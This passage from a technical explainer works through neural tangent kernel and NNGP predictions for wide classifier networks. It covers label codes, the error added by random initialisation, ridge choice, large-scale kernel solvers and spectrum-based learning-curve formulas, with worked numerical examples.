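The second formula is the probability that u and v are both positive, because the derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Lee and colleagues also give closed forms for the expectations when the nonlinearity is the error function, erf. Most other nonlinearities require numerical integration over two variables.

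### Two unit vectors at 60 degrees

Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, so that x·x′ = 0.5. To keep the numbers simple, leave out the biases, scale the first layer so that Q¹(x, x′) = x·x′, and set σ_w² = 2 in the later layers. ReLU layers then keep Q(x, x) at 1 at every depth.

For one hidden layer, θ = π/3. The first expectation is (0.866 + 1.047)/(2π) = 0.3045, so Q² = 2 × 0.3045 = 0.609. The second expectation is exactly 1/3, so

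Θ² = 0.609 + 2 × (1/3) × 0.5 = 0.942

The last layer contributes 0.609 of this and the first layer 0.333. When an input is paired with itself, θ = 0 and each layer contributes 1, so Θ²(x, x) = 2. Repeating the step gives the kernels of deeper networks.

| Hidden layers | Q(x, x′) | Θ(x, x′) | Θ(x, x) | Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
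| 2 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |

As depth increases, the two inputs become more similar under the NNGP kernel and slightly less similar under the NTK. The NTK's diagonal also grows with depth, so the same ridge is a weaker penalty for a deeper network.

Most software uses the standard convention of the previous section, which has no factor σ_w/√N in the formula. The network computes the same function before training, but gradient descent moves its layers at different relative speeds. Lee and colleagues show that such a network trains like one in the convention above whose learning rate for each layer's weights is proportional to N/σ_w². A first layer that takes 784 pixels as input therefore contributes far less to the kernel than a hidden layer with 10,000 inputs, and its share approaches zero as the width grows. To predict the error of a network trained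 this way, one has to multiply each layer's contribution to the kernel by N/σ_w².

### The same kernel for every class

The NNGP entries that link two different classes are zero because each class has its own output weights, which are independent and have mean zero. Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, notes that this holds at any width in a network with one hidden layer. Infinite width is needed only to make the outputs Gaussian. In Antognini's experiments, with ten million random networks at each width m, the deviation from a Gaussian shrank roughly as 1/m.

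At finite width, the two scores have zero covariance but are still dependent because they use the same hidden units. A draw that makes those units unusually large makes both scores more variable. This shared fluctuation disappears in the infinite-width limit, so the scores become independent, as Neal described.

The NTK needs one more step because training also changes the layers that all classes share. Those layers' contribution to the entry for classes a and b contains the product of the two classes' output weights, averaged over the m units of the last hidden layer. When a and b are the same class, this is an average of squares and tends to a positive constant. For different classes the product has mean zero, so the average is of order 1/√m. In the limit, with the entries sorted by class, the nC × nC matrix has C identical n × n blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training on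 squared error then changes each class's scores according to that class's targets alone. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that the C outputs remain independent random functions throughout training, and they attribute this to the absence of feature learning.

Inverting a general nC × nC matrix takes time proportional to C³n³, but Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* that the block structure reduces this to n³. For ten classes, this makes the inversion a thousand times faster.

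The same structure limits what the network can learn from having many classes. Let b(x) be the column of n numbers (Θ + δI)⁻¹Θ(X, x), which are the weights that the training examples receive in a prediction at x. With one-hot labels and no initial function, the score for class c is the sum of the weights of that class's own examples:

s_c(x) = Σ bᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in class c

Because b(x) does not depend on the labels, relabelling some dogs as wolves leaves the cat score unchanged, and the new dog and wolf scores add up to the old dog score. This split can change the predicted label. If an image scores 0.5 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and the dog score splits into 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for wolf, the argmax rule now chooses cat. A wide network in the kernel regime cannot learn that dogs and wolves resemble each other from the fact that they were once a single class. This problem never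 arises with two classes, because there is only one rival score.

### Label codes and the argmax

One-hot labels are only one way of turning classes into numbers. Suppose the target is α for the correct class and β for every other, with α larger than β. The scores are linear in the targets, so the score for class c becomes

(α − β) s_c(x) + β A(x)

where A(x) is the sum of all n weights in b(x). The factor is positive and the second term is the same for every class, so the argmax does not change. Centred one-hot labels, which subtract 1/C from every entry, are the case α = 1 − 1/C and β = −1/C. With ten classes they are the targets of 0.9 and −0.1 that Lee, Bahri and colleagues used on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

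A simplex code uses only C − 1 outputs. It assigns class c a vector v_c of length 1, chosen so that v_a·v_b = −1/(C − 1) for any two different classes. For three classes the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network learns to output the vector of the correct class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector has the largest inner product with the output. The output at x is Σ_a s_a(x) v_a, so the inner product for class c is

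s_c − (A − s_c)/(C − 1) = [C/(C − 1)] s_c − A/(C − 1)

The inner product for class c is again a positive factor times s_c plus a term common to all classes. For C = 2, the code vectors are 1 and −1 and the inner product for the first class is s₁ − s₂, so the argmax rule reduces to taking the sign of the single score s₁ − s₂.

The equivalence holds for any ridge that all classes share. It also holds when training stops early, because stopping changes b(x) but does not make it depend on the labels. It fails if rare classes have larger targets than common ones. It also fails for cross-entropy, because the softmax kernel classifier of the previous section is not linear in the labels.

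### Three training points and three classes

Suppose the training inputs are three unit vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃, each at 60 degrees to the other two and each in its own class. With one hidden layer, the NTK matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 everywhere else. If the test input is 2x₁ + x₂ scaled to length 1, its angles to the training inputs are 19.1, 40.9 and 55.5 degrees, and the recursion gives kernel values of 1.793, 1.377 and 1.047.

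A matrix with equal diagonal entries p and equal off-diagonal entries q is easy to invert by hand. The weight of training point i is

bᵢ = [kᵢ − q S/(p + 2q)]/(p − q)

where kᵢ is its kernel value with the test input and S is the sum of the three values. Here S = 4.217, and the subtracted term is 1.023. The weights are therefore 0.728, 0.335 and 0.023. Each class has one example, so these are also the one-hot scores.

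| Label code | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Squared error if class 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.728 | 0.335 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Centred one-hot | 0.367 | −0.027 | −0.339 | 0.184 |
| Simplex | 0.550 | −0.041 | −0.509 | 0.276 |

In the simplex row, the entries are inner products with the three code vectors, and the squared error is computed on the network's two outputs. The prediction is class 1 under all three codes, but the squared errors differ, partly because the codes have different scales. A predicted squared error is therefore meaningful only if the code used to train the network is also given.

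### One network, many networks and the Bayesian posterior

These scores are averages over initialisations. A single trained network adds what remains of its initial function, which is f₀(x) − b(x)ᵀf₀(X) for each class. Since f₀ is a Gaussian process with covariance Q, the remainder is Gaussian too, and its covariance between two inputs x and x′ follows by multiplying out:

Q(x, x′) − b(x)ᵀQ(X, x′) − Q(x, X)b(x′) + b(x)ᵀQ(X, X)b(x′)

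In the formula, Q describes how the initial function varies, and Θ determines, through b, how training corrects it. Every class has the same covariance, and the remainders of different classes are independent. Lee and colleagues tested the formula for the ridgeless case on 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formula throughout training.

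In the three-point example the variance is 0.027, so each score has a standard deviation of 0.164. Class 1 leads class 2 by 0.394 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.232, so some initialisations will give the other label.

A third predictor is the Bayesian posterior of the NNGP. It treats the random network as a prior over functions and conditions on the training labels. Its mean is the regression formula with Q in place of Θ, and in the ridgeless case its variance is Q(x, x) − Q(x, X)Q(X, X)⁻¹Q(X, x). Lee and colleagues noted that training only the last layer corresponds to this inference, with each random initialization yielding one exact sample from the posterior. Training all the layers does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

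The spread of fully trained networks is never smaller than the posterior spread, because the posterior weights Q(X, X)⁻¹Q(X, x) predict f₀(x) from f₀(X) with the smallest mean squared error, and the NTK weights b(x) are generally different. In the example, the two spreads differ very little.

| Predictor | Scores for the three classes | Standard deviation of each | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
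| Average over initialisations | 0.728, 0.335, 0.023 | 0 | An average of many networks, or a network whose initial function is zero |
| Single trained network | The same on average | 0.164 | One network with all its layers trained |
| NNGP posterior | 0.744, 0.345, −0.009 | 0.163 | A Bayesian network, or one with only its last layer trained |

The middle row predicts the error of an ordinary trained network. The top row understates the squared error, and the bottom row applies to a different training method. The NNGP posterior is still a good classifier. Lee (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that NNGP kernels frequently outperform the NTK. Adlam and colleagues choose labels by the argmax of the posterior mean. They also test a version with a softmax, which is closer to a true model of class labels but has no closed form and needs random sampling.

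The spread can also be computed without the formula or an ensemble. Zanger and colleagues train a network with several outputs to match a second, untrained network at the training inputs. At any other input, the outputs of the two networks differ. In the infinite-width limit, half of the squared difference, averaged over K outputs, has exactly the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. This works because the outputs of one wide network are as independent as those of separate networks.

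### What a random initial function adds to the error

*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected squared error of a converged network into two parts. The first is the error of the same network started from the zero function. The second is the error kernel regression would make in learning the initial function from its values at the n training inputs. This second part is the variance above, averaged over test inputs, and it occurs once for each of the C class scores. In the three-point example, if class 1 is correct, it adds 0.081 to a squared error of 0.186.

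Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, extend this to training that stops at any time. Starting from f₀ and learning the true function f\* gives the same error as starting from zero and learning f\* − f₀. Even when f\* is smooth, f\* − f₀ is as rough as f₀, which is much rougher than the functions the NTK learns easily. They prove that the squared error then falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where d is the input dimension. The lower bound assumes noisy targets and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, but a nearly matching upper bound holds more generally.

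At this rate, halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples for d = 10 and about 10⁷⁹ times as many for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. If the initial function is zero and the target belongs to the kernel's function space, it takes fewer than 4 times as many for d = 10. Chen and colleagues checked the direction of the effect by training networks on artificial data in 5 and 10 dimensions, where the error fell faster with n when the initial function was zero. They also estimated the smoothness of the true function for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and found it far greater than that of f₀. They conclude that NTK theory cannot fully explain why real networks do well.

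That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports for classifiers. The rate describes squared error as n goes to infinity, while the misclassification rate rises only where the remainder of f₀ is large enough to change which class scores highest. The size of the effect also depends on the targets. Doubling the gap between α and β doubles the learned part of every score but leaves the remainder of f₀ unchanged, so label codes that are equivalent on average are not equivalent for a single network. The covariance formula, unlike the asymptotic rate, shows how much the initial function matters at a given n.

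There are several ways to remove it. Mirrored initialisation, which Zhang and colleagues call antisymmetrical, uses two copies of the network that start with identical parameters and outputs

f(x) = [f₁(x) − f₂(x)]/√2

The output starts at exactly zero for every class. Each copy's gradients enter the kernel with weight 1/2, so the empirical NTK at initialisation equals that of one copy. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes the construction for one hidden layer, which duplicates the hidden units and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. The copies have separate parameters, so they can diverge during training. Zhang and colleagues found that the trick also sped up training and lowered the error of networks outside the kernel regime.

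Doubling the network requires more computation. One alternative is to store the initial parameters and subtract f₀(x) from every output, which requires a second evaluation of the network at each input. Another is to average many networks, which divides the variance by the number of networks. None of these methods helps predict the error of an existing network that started from an ordinary random function.

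### Ill-conditioned matrices and the choice of ridge

The ridgeless formula needs an invertible kernel matrix. For a ReLU network with biases and distinct training inputs, the proof by Yu and colleagues shows that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive, so it is invertible. Without biases, the matrix can be singular. If x and 2x are both training inputs, the network's output at 2x is always twice its output at x, so two rows of the matrix are multiples of each other. Muyskens, Priest and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence of NNGP Kernel and the Matérn Kernel*, show that inputs must be normalised to produce valid NNGP kernels. They also find that under certain circumstances the NNGP's predictions closely match those of the Matérn kernel, a standard kernel based on the distance between inputs. Where they match, the simpler Matérn kernel can serve as a rough check on the code.

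Solving a linear system can be inaccurate even when the matrix is invertible. The solution loses a number of decimal digits roughly equal to the base-10 logarithm of the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For two unit vectors 1 degree apart, which might represent two nearly identical photographs, the 2 × 2 NTK matrix of a network with one hidden layer has a condition number of about 680, and the NNGP matrix about 13,000. Single-precision arithmetic carries about seven digits, so the NNGP calculation would keep only about three. Large datasets contain many near-duplicates, and deeper networks push NNGP values closer together. Lee (2020) reports that floating-point precision limits the performance of kernels beyond a critical dataset size.

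A ridge raises every eigenvalue by δ and so repairs the matrix, but it also changes the predictor. If the two photographs have different labels, the ridgeless NTK fit gives them coefficients of about 85 and −85. With δ = 0.1 these fall to about 5 and −5. Which δ to use depends on how the network was trained:

- For a network trained to convergence without a penalty, δ should be just large enough for a stable calculation. This small value is often called jitter. If changing it by a factor of ten changes the predicted labels, the numbers are not reliable.
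- For a network with the penalty ½δ‖θ − θ₀‖² from the previous section, the ridge is the same δ.
- For a network that stopped after time t at learning rate η, no ridge is exactly right. Training recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of the part of the targets along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, while a ridge recovers λ/(λ + δ). Setting δ = 1/(ηt) makes the two similar but not equal. At λ = δ they are 0.63 and 0.50. The exact formula costs little more, since it only replaces Θ⁻¹ with Θ⁻¹(I − exp(−ηΘt)).

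Choosing δ by held-out accuracy is a mistake in this calculation, because the resulting δ may describe a better classifier than the network in question. It is a sensible method when the goal is to build a good kernel classifier.

### Memory, time and software

The kernel matrix has n² entries, which take up 20 gigabytes in double precision for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The standard direct method, Cholesky factorisation, takes about n³/3 operations, so a dataset 100 times larger takes a million times as long. After the factorisation, each additional class takes only about 2n² operations, so even 1,000 classes add little to the total for 50,000 images.

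The open-source library described in *Neural Tangents* (2019) automates the recursion. The user specifies an architecture layer by layer, and the library returns the kernels and the exact predictions after any amount of training. In its documentation, the predictions closely match those of an ensemble of 100 trained networks of width 2,048. The kernel of a fully connected network takes little compute because each entry depends only on the inner products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′. Convolutional kernels can take far more. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports around 300 GPU hours to compute the kernel of one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, compared with less than one GPU minute for a standard Gaussian kernel.

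Adlam and colleagues went up to five million examples by splitting the matrix into blocks and computing each block on whichever machine was free. The stored matrix took up about 100 terabytes. They solved the system with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. Each step takes about n² operations, and the number of steps depends on the condition number. A preconditioner, which is an easily computed approximation to the matrix's inverse, reduces the condition number. They found preconditioning essential for neural kernels, whose eigenvalues span several orders of magnitude, and they still needed double precision.

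*GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra* (2026) tested when preconditioning speeds up ordinary ridge regression, which leads to the same kind of linear system. A randomised preconditioner made conjugate gradients about seven times faster on a GPU when the eigenvalues decayed quickly and the ridge was 10⁻⁶, but slightly slower when the eigenvalues decayed slowly and the ridge was 0.01. A nearly ridgeless neural kernel is closer to the first case.

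Each class is a separate right-hand side, so an iterative solver's work grows in proportion to C unless it handles the classes together. Adlam and colleagues name the 1,000 classes and the image resolution of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as the two remaining obstacles to applying neural kernels to it.

Newer solvers avoid the full kernel matrix. Most replace the n training points with p randomly chosen centres and fit one coefficient per centre and class. Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026) compared five solvers on the same hardware in *BLOKS*. Their ten-class datasets include CIFAR-5m, with about five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, and SVHN, with photographs of house numbers.

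| Solver | Method | Time on CIFAR-5m | Time on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falkon | Conjugate gradients on p centres, storing a p × p matrix | 14 min | 1 min |
| Joker | Updates one block of coefficients at a time | 1 h | 52 s |
| EigenPro 4 | Stochastic gradient descent on p centres | 1 h | 2 min |
| Bloks | Conjugate gradients on p centres, preconditioned in small blocks | 2 h | 1 min |
| ASkotch | Updates blocks of the full n-point problem | Too slow to complete | 1 h |

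ASkotch took an hour on SVHN because it does not support several classes and Vitale and colleagues had to run it ten times, once per class. Falkon is fastest on the large datasets, but its p × p matrix limits it to about 100,000 centres on their hardware. Bloks reached 3.2 million centres on a physics dataset in under 15 hours, and its accuracy kept rising as p increased.

These solvers suit standard kernels, whose entries are quick enough to recompute at every step. They should suit fully connected neural kernels too, but Adlam and colleagues found recomputation infeasible for convolutional ones that need heavy computation. Reducing n points to p centres gives a good classifier with little computation, but that classifier no longer corresponds to the trained network. On 1.6 million images, Adlam and colleagues compared four such approximations, with ranks or block sizes up to 50,000, and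 all of them made clearly more errors than conjugate gradients on the full kernel. For predicting a network's error, an exact solution on a smaller training set is safer than an approximate one on a larger set, provided the network is trained on the same smaller set.

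## Predicting the squared error of the scores from the kernel's spectrum

Solving the regression on one training set gives the scores that a wide network trained on that set will produce, but finding the error still requires held-out examples with known labels. Several groups have derived a formula that predicts the squared error in advance, averaged over all training sets of size n. It requires the ridge δ, the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and the target's expansion in those eigenfunctions. The original formula is for a single score, but it extends to C classes almost unchanged.

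### Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions

An eigenfunction φ of a kernel k satisfies

E[k(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λ φ(x)

where the average runs over inputs x′ from the data distribution and the number λ is the eigenvalue. Functions that vary slowly over the data usually survive this averaging well and have large eigenvalues, while rapidly varying ones nearly cancel out. One can choose the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … so that each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero. The kernel is then a sum over them:

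k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

A target function can also be written as a sum of the eigenfunctions, Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x). The number vᵢ² is the target's power in eigenfunction i, and the powers add up to the target's mean square. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions depend on the data as well as the kernel, so the same network has different spectra on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The formulas

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give the result in a compact form. The first equation determines a threshold κ, and everything else follows from it:

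Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ rᵢ²)

squared error = E₀ × [Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²]

- rᵢ is the learnability of eigenfunction i, the fraction of it that the regression recovers on average.
- E₀ is the overfitting coefficient. If the targets were pure noise of variance 1, the squared error would be E₀.
- The sum in the bracket is the bias, which is the squared error of the prediction after averaging over training sets.
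- ε² is the variance of the label noise. The squared error on the left also counts noise in the test labels.

The left side of the first equation falls as κ rises, so the equation has only one solution, and κ shrinks as n grows. The regression almost completely recovers eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above κ and barely recovers those far below it.

Simon and colleagues prove that, without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n, the number of training points, for every training set and every kernel with an invertible kernel matrix. They illustrate this with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions of a kernel on those points in turn as the target. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for regression with the NTK, and approximately for wide trained networks. Raising one eigenvalue can therefore make its eigenfunction more learnable only by making others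 less learnable, and a ridge reduces the total.

### A spectrum with two levels

Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, and there is no ridge. With n = 100, the threshold solves

10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 100

which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. The learnability is about 0.99 for each of the ten large eigenfunctions and 0.09 for each of the small ones. The large ones account for 9.9 of the 100 units and the small ones share the other 90.1. The squares of the learnabilities add up to 17.9, so E₀ = 100/(100 − 17.9) ≈ 1.22.

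| n | κ | Learnability, large eigenvalues | Learnability, small eigenvalues | E₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.730 | 0.003 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 0.0479 | 0.954 | 0.020 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| 300 | 0.00245 | 0.998 | 0.290 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000101 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 101 |

At n = 1,000 nearly all the learnability has gone to 1,010 functions, almost none is left to absorb noise, and E₀ rises to about 100. The same would happen at n = 10 if the small eigenvalues were zero, but they prevent it by acting as a ridge. When κ is much larger than 0.001, each small eigenfunction adds about 0.001/κ to the equation, so all thousand together add about 1/κ, as a ridge of δ = 1 would. Many small eigenvalues therefore regularise the large ones even when the fit passes through every training label.

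### Where the formulas come from

*Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (Sollich, 2001) derives an equivalent result for Gaussian process regression by working out how the error changes when one more example joins the training set. The change is a ratio, and Sollich approximated its average by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. Here nκ equals δ plus the average posterior variance, which is the expected squared error if the target really came from the Gaussian process with covariance k and noise variance δ. The approximation becomes exact as the input dimension goes to infinity. The predicted curves of error against n can have several peaks, because eigenfunctions that the regression has not yet learned act as noise for the ones it is learning. Simulations with ten-dimensional inputs showed up to three peaks, as predicted.

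*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) applies a similar approximation to kernel regression and wide networks, including the ridgeless case. *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same threshold using random matrix theory and uses it to estimate the error without knowing the spectrum.

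The derivation by Simon and colleagues needs little more than linear algebra. Let φᵢ now stand for the column of values that eigenfunction i takes at the n training inputs, so that K = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ. If the target is eigenfunction i itself, the regression formula recovers the fraction

λᵢ φᵢᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ φᵢ

1. Adding this up over all i gives the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, which equals n − δ tr(K + δI)⁻¹. This is exact, and with no ridge it is n.
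2. Let K₋ᵢ be K without the term for eigenfunction i. A standard identity for matrix inverses turns the fraction into λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1/aᵢ), with aᵢ = φᵢᵀ(K₋ᵢ + δI)⁻¹φᵢ. This is exact too.
3. If the values in φᵢ are independent of the other eigenfunctions, aᵢ is close to the trace of (K₋ᵢ + δI)⁻¹. Removing one eigenfunction out of many barely changes that trace, so every aᵢ is close to the same number, 1/κ.
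4. Step 1 then becomes Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n − δ/κ, which is the equation for κ.

The overfitting coefficient comes from the spread across training sets. By differentiating the learnabilities with respect to the eigenvalues, Simon and colleagues find that the recovered coefficient of eigenfunction i has variance rᵢ²/n times the total squared error. The total error E is therefore the bias and noise B plus a variance that is itself proportional to E:

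E = B + E × Σᵢ rᵢ²/n

Solving for E gives E = E₀B.

### When the eigenfunctions do not behave like Gaussians

Only step 3 and the calculation of the variance are approximate. Both treat the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input as independent Gaussian numbers, an assumption called Gaussian universality. This is not literally true. For a single Gaussian input z, two typical eigenfunctions are z and (z² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because the first determines the second, and the second is not Gaussian, because it never falls below −0.71. The formulas still work if the sums in aᵢ average out as they would for independent Gaussians.

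Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, used an exactly solvable case to show that no approximation based on the eigenvalues alone can be accurate for every kernel. How much this matters depends heavily on the ridge. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove the same error bounds for real kernel eigenfunctions as for independent Gaussian ones when δ/n is at least of the order of the n-th largest eigenvalue. When δ/n is much smaller, label noise can increase the error far more than the Gaussian theory predicts. In their experiments with almost no ridge, the variance stayed bounded for the Laplacian kernel, which depends on the distance between inputs, but kept growing with n for the NTK of a network with one hidden layer.

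The derivation suggests that this happens because the inverse matrix in aᵢ can have a few very large eigenvalues without a ridge, so a few directions dominate the sum and it no longer averages out. A ridge caps those eigenvalues at 1/δ.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that results based on the Gaussian assumption apply only when the ridge is strong. That is too broad as a practical rule, because in their own Laplacian experiment the weak-ridge error stayed bounded, as it does for independent features. Their analysis also fixes the input dimension while n grows without limit, and their NTK experiment used inputs from a two-dimensional disk. But a ridgeless NTK describes a network trained to convergence on squared error without a penalty, so results based on the Gaussian assumption should be used with caution on noisy low-dimensional data.

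In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found a case where the theory fails because of this assumption. Each of their inputs is a list of example pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, plus one more x whose y the model must predict. They trained a Gaussian kernel on lists with eight pairs, four possible rules and a single number for each x. They then repeated the regression on Gaussian data with matching moments, so the theoretical curve was the same for both. The error on the Gaussian data followed the curve at every n. The error on the real lists also followed it, except near the interpolation peak, where the error spikes. There it exceeded the curve, most visibly when the ridge was small. Because the two datasets share a predicted spectrum, a mistake in the spectrum cannot explain the gap. They saw no such failure when each x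 had more than one number.

### Several classes at once

Neither κ, the learnabilities nor E₀ contains the labels. They depend only on the kernel, the data distribution, n and δ, so all C classes share them. Simon and colleagues note that their results extend easily to targets with several components. Write v_{c,i} for the coefficient of class c's one-hot target on eigenfunction i, and Vᵢ = Σ_c v²_{c,i} for the power of all the classes together. The squared error, summed over classes, is then

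E₀ × [Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)² Vᵢ + Σ_c ε_c²]

where ε_c² is the noise variance of class c's target. The classes do not divide the n units of learnability among themselves. Each eigenfunction is as learnable with 1,000 classes as with two, and extra classes do harm only if they move power into eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

With ten equally common classes, centred one-hot labels and no label noise, the ten targets have a total power of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which is also the squared error of a classifier that outputs zero for every class. If nine tenths of this power lies in the ten large eigenfunctions of the two-level spectrum and the rest in the small ones, the bias at n = 100 is about 0.075, nearly all of it from the small eigenfunctions. Multiplying by 1.22 gives a squared error of 0.091. The misclassification rate is then at most 18%, by the bound from the first section.

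The last column below adds noise with a total variance of 0.1, roughly what results when 5% of the labels are wrong at random.

| n | Squared error, no noise | Squared error, noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.319 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.129 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.213 |
| 300 | 0.066 | 0.212 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 10.1 |

At n = 1,000, a ridge of δ = 1 would cut the error from 10.1 to 0.16 with noise, but raise it from 0.0009 to 0.04 without noise.

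The formulas assume Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input, which real one-hot labels do not quite satisfy. If an image belongs to class c with probability p, its label for that class has variance p(1 − p), which is large for ambiguous images and zero for clear ones. Replacing these variances with their average is a further approximation.

A network that starts from a random function f₀ in effect learns f\* − f₀ from zero. Averaged over initialisations, this adds the variance of f₀'s coefficient on eigenfunction i to v²_{c,i} for every class c. Summed over classes, the added variance grows in proportion to C, while the total power of the one-hot targets never exceeds 1.

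The argmax rule also depends on the joint spread of the scores, which the total squared error does not show. Every class uses the same training inputs, so the scores fluctuate jointly from one training set to another. Kernel regression is linear in the targets, so the variance formula for a single score can be applied to the sum of two targets. The result is that the recovered coefficients of classes a and b on eigenfunction i have covariance

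(E₀ rᵢ²/n) × [Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ)² v_{a,j} v_{b,j} + ε_{ab}]

where ε_{ab} is the covariance of the noise in the two targets. With two classes and centred labels the second score is always minus the first, so a single variance is enough. With more classes the full C × C table of covariances matters.

### Finding the spectrum

The formulas require the kernel's spectrum. The direct way to estimate it is to compute the kernel matrix on a large sample of N inputs and diagonalise it. The matrix's eigenvalues divided by N estimate the kernel's eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors give the eigenfunctions at the sampled inputs. This works for any kernel, but the estimates of the small eigenvalues are unreliable.

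Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replace the diagonalisation with an explicit approximation. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product, which include the NNGP kernel and NTK of fully connected networks. For inputs of one typical length, such a kernel is a power series in the inner product:

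k(x, x′) = Σⱼ (cⱼ/j!) (x·x′)ʲ

Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the data, and let z₁, z₂, … be the coordinates of an input along the corresponding principal directions, rescaled to variance 1. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. A product with degree α₁ in z₁, α₂ in z₂ and so on, and total degree j, has the eigenvalue

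λ = cⱼ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

For example, if every cⱼ of the kernel is 1 and the data has γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.005, the linear function z₁ has eigenvalue 0.1, the quadratic polynomial in z₁ has 0.01, and the linear function z₂ has 0.005. The regression therefore needs fewer examples to learn the quadratic polynomial in the main direction, z₁, than to learn the linear function of the minor direction, z₂.

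Hermite polynomials appear because the terms of the power series shrink quickly. The constant term dominates, and its eigenfunction is the constant function. The linear term then gives the linear functions, the quadratic term gives the part of the quadratic functions that is uncorrelated with the constant and linear ones, and so on. For Gaussian data, the resulting functions are exactly the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a power series whose coefficients fall off very fast. For real data, the approximation is a hypothesis to test. The Gaussian assumption here is about the inputs, while the one in the error formulas is about the values of the eigenfunctions.

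The coefficients also show what a network cannot learn. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, like the one in the earlier examples, c₃ and every higher odd coefficient are zero. On inputs of equal length, this network's NTK has no cubic eigenfunctions, so the network cannot learn a cubic part of a class's target from any number of examples. Adding biases makes these odd coefficients nonzero.

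### Two measurements

With this approximation, a prediction needs two measurements from the data, the covariance matrix of the inputs and the coefficients vᵢ. Measuring the coefficients requires labels. Karkada and colleagues estimated 30,000 coefficients from 80,000 labelled examples.

Estimating the target's coefficients was the harder part. Ordinary least squares gave poor estimates because it spreads the target too evenly over the polynomials. Fitting the polynomials one at a time, from low degree to high, worked for Gaussian data. On images the polynomials overlap slightly, so this method counted some power twice. The version that worked starts by making the polynomials orthogonal on the sample, again from low degree to high, and then takes the inner product of each with the labels. It treats the remaining power as noise.

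The second measurement uses many labels, so the prediction does not come from the inputs alone. Karkada and colleagues point out that recovering the whole target function from the sample would be as hard as the original learning problem. The benefit is that the same coefficients can be used for many kernels, ridges and training set sizes.

### How close the predictions came

Karkada and colleagues compared predicted learning curves with those of actual kernel regressions on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used a ridge of 0.001, up to 50 runs and 5,000 test examples per run. In their plots, the predicted curves closely follow the measured ones. On ImageNet they also predicted how many examples a Laplace kernel needs to bring the squared error on various polynomial targets down to 0.5, and the predictions matched the measurements in both absolute number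 and trend.

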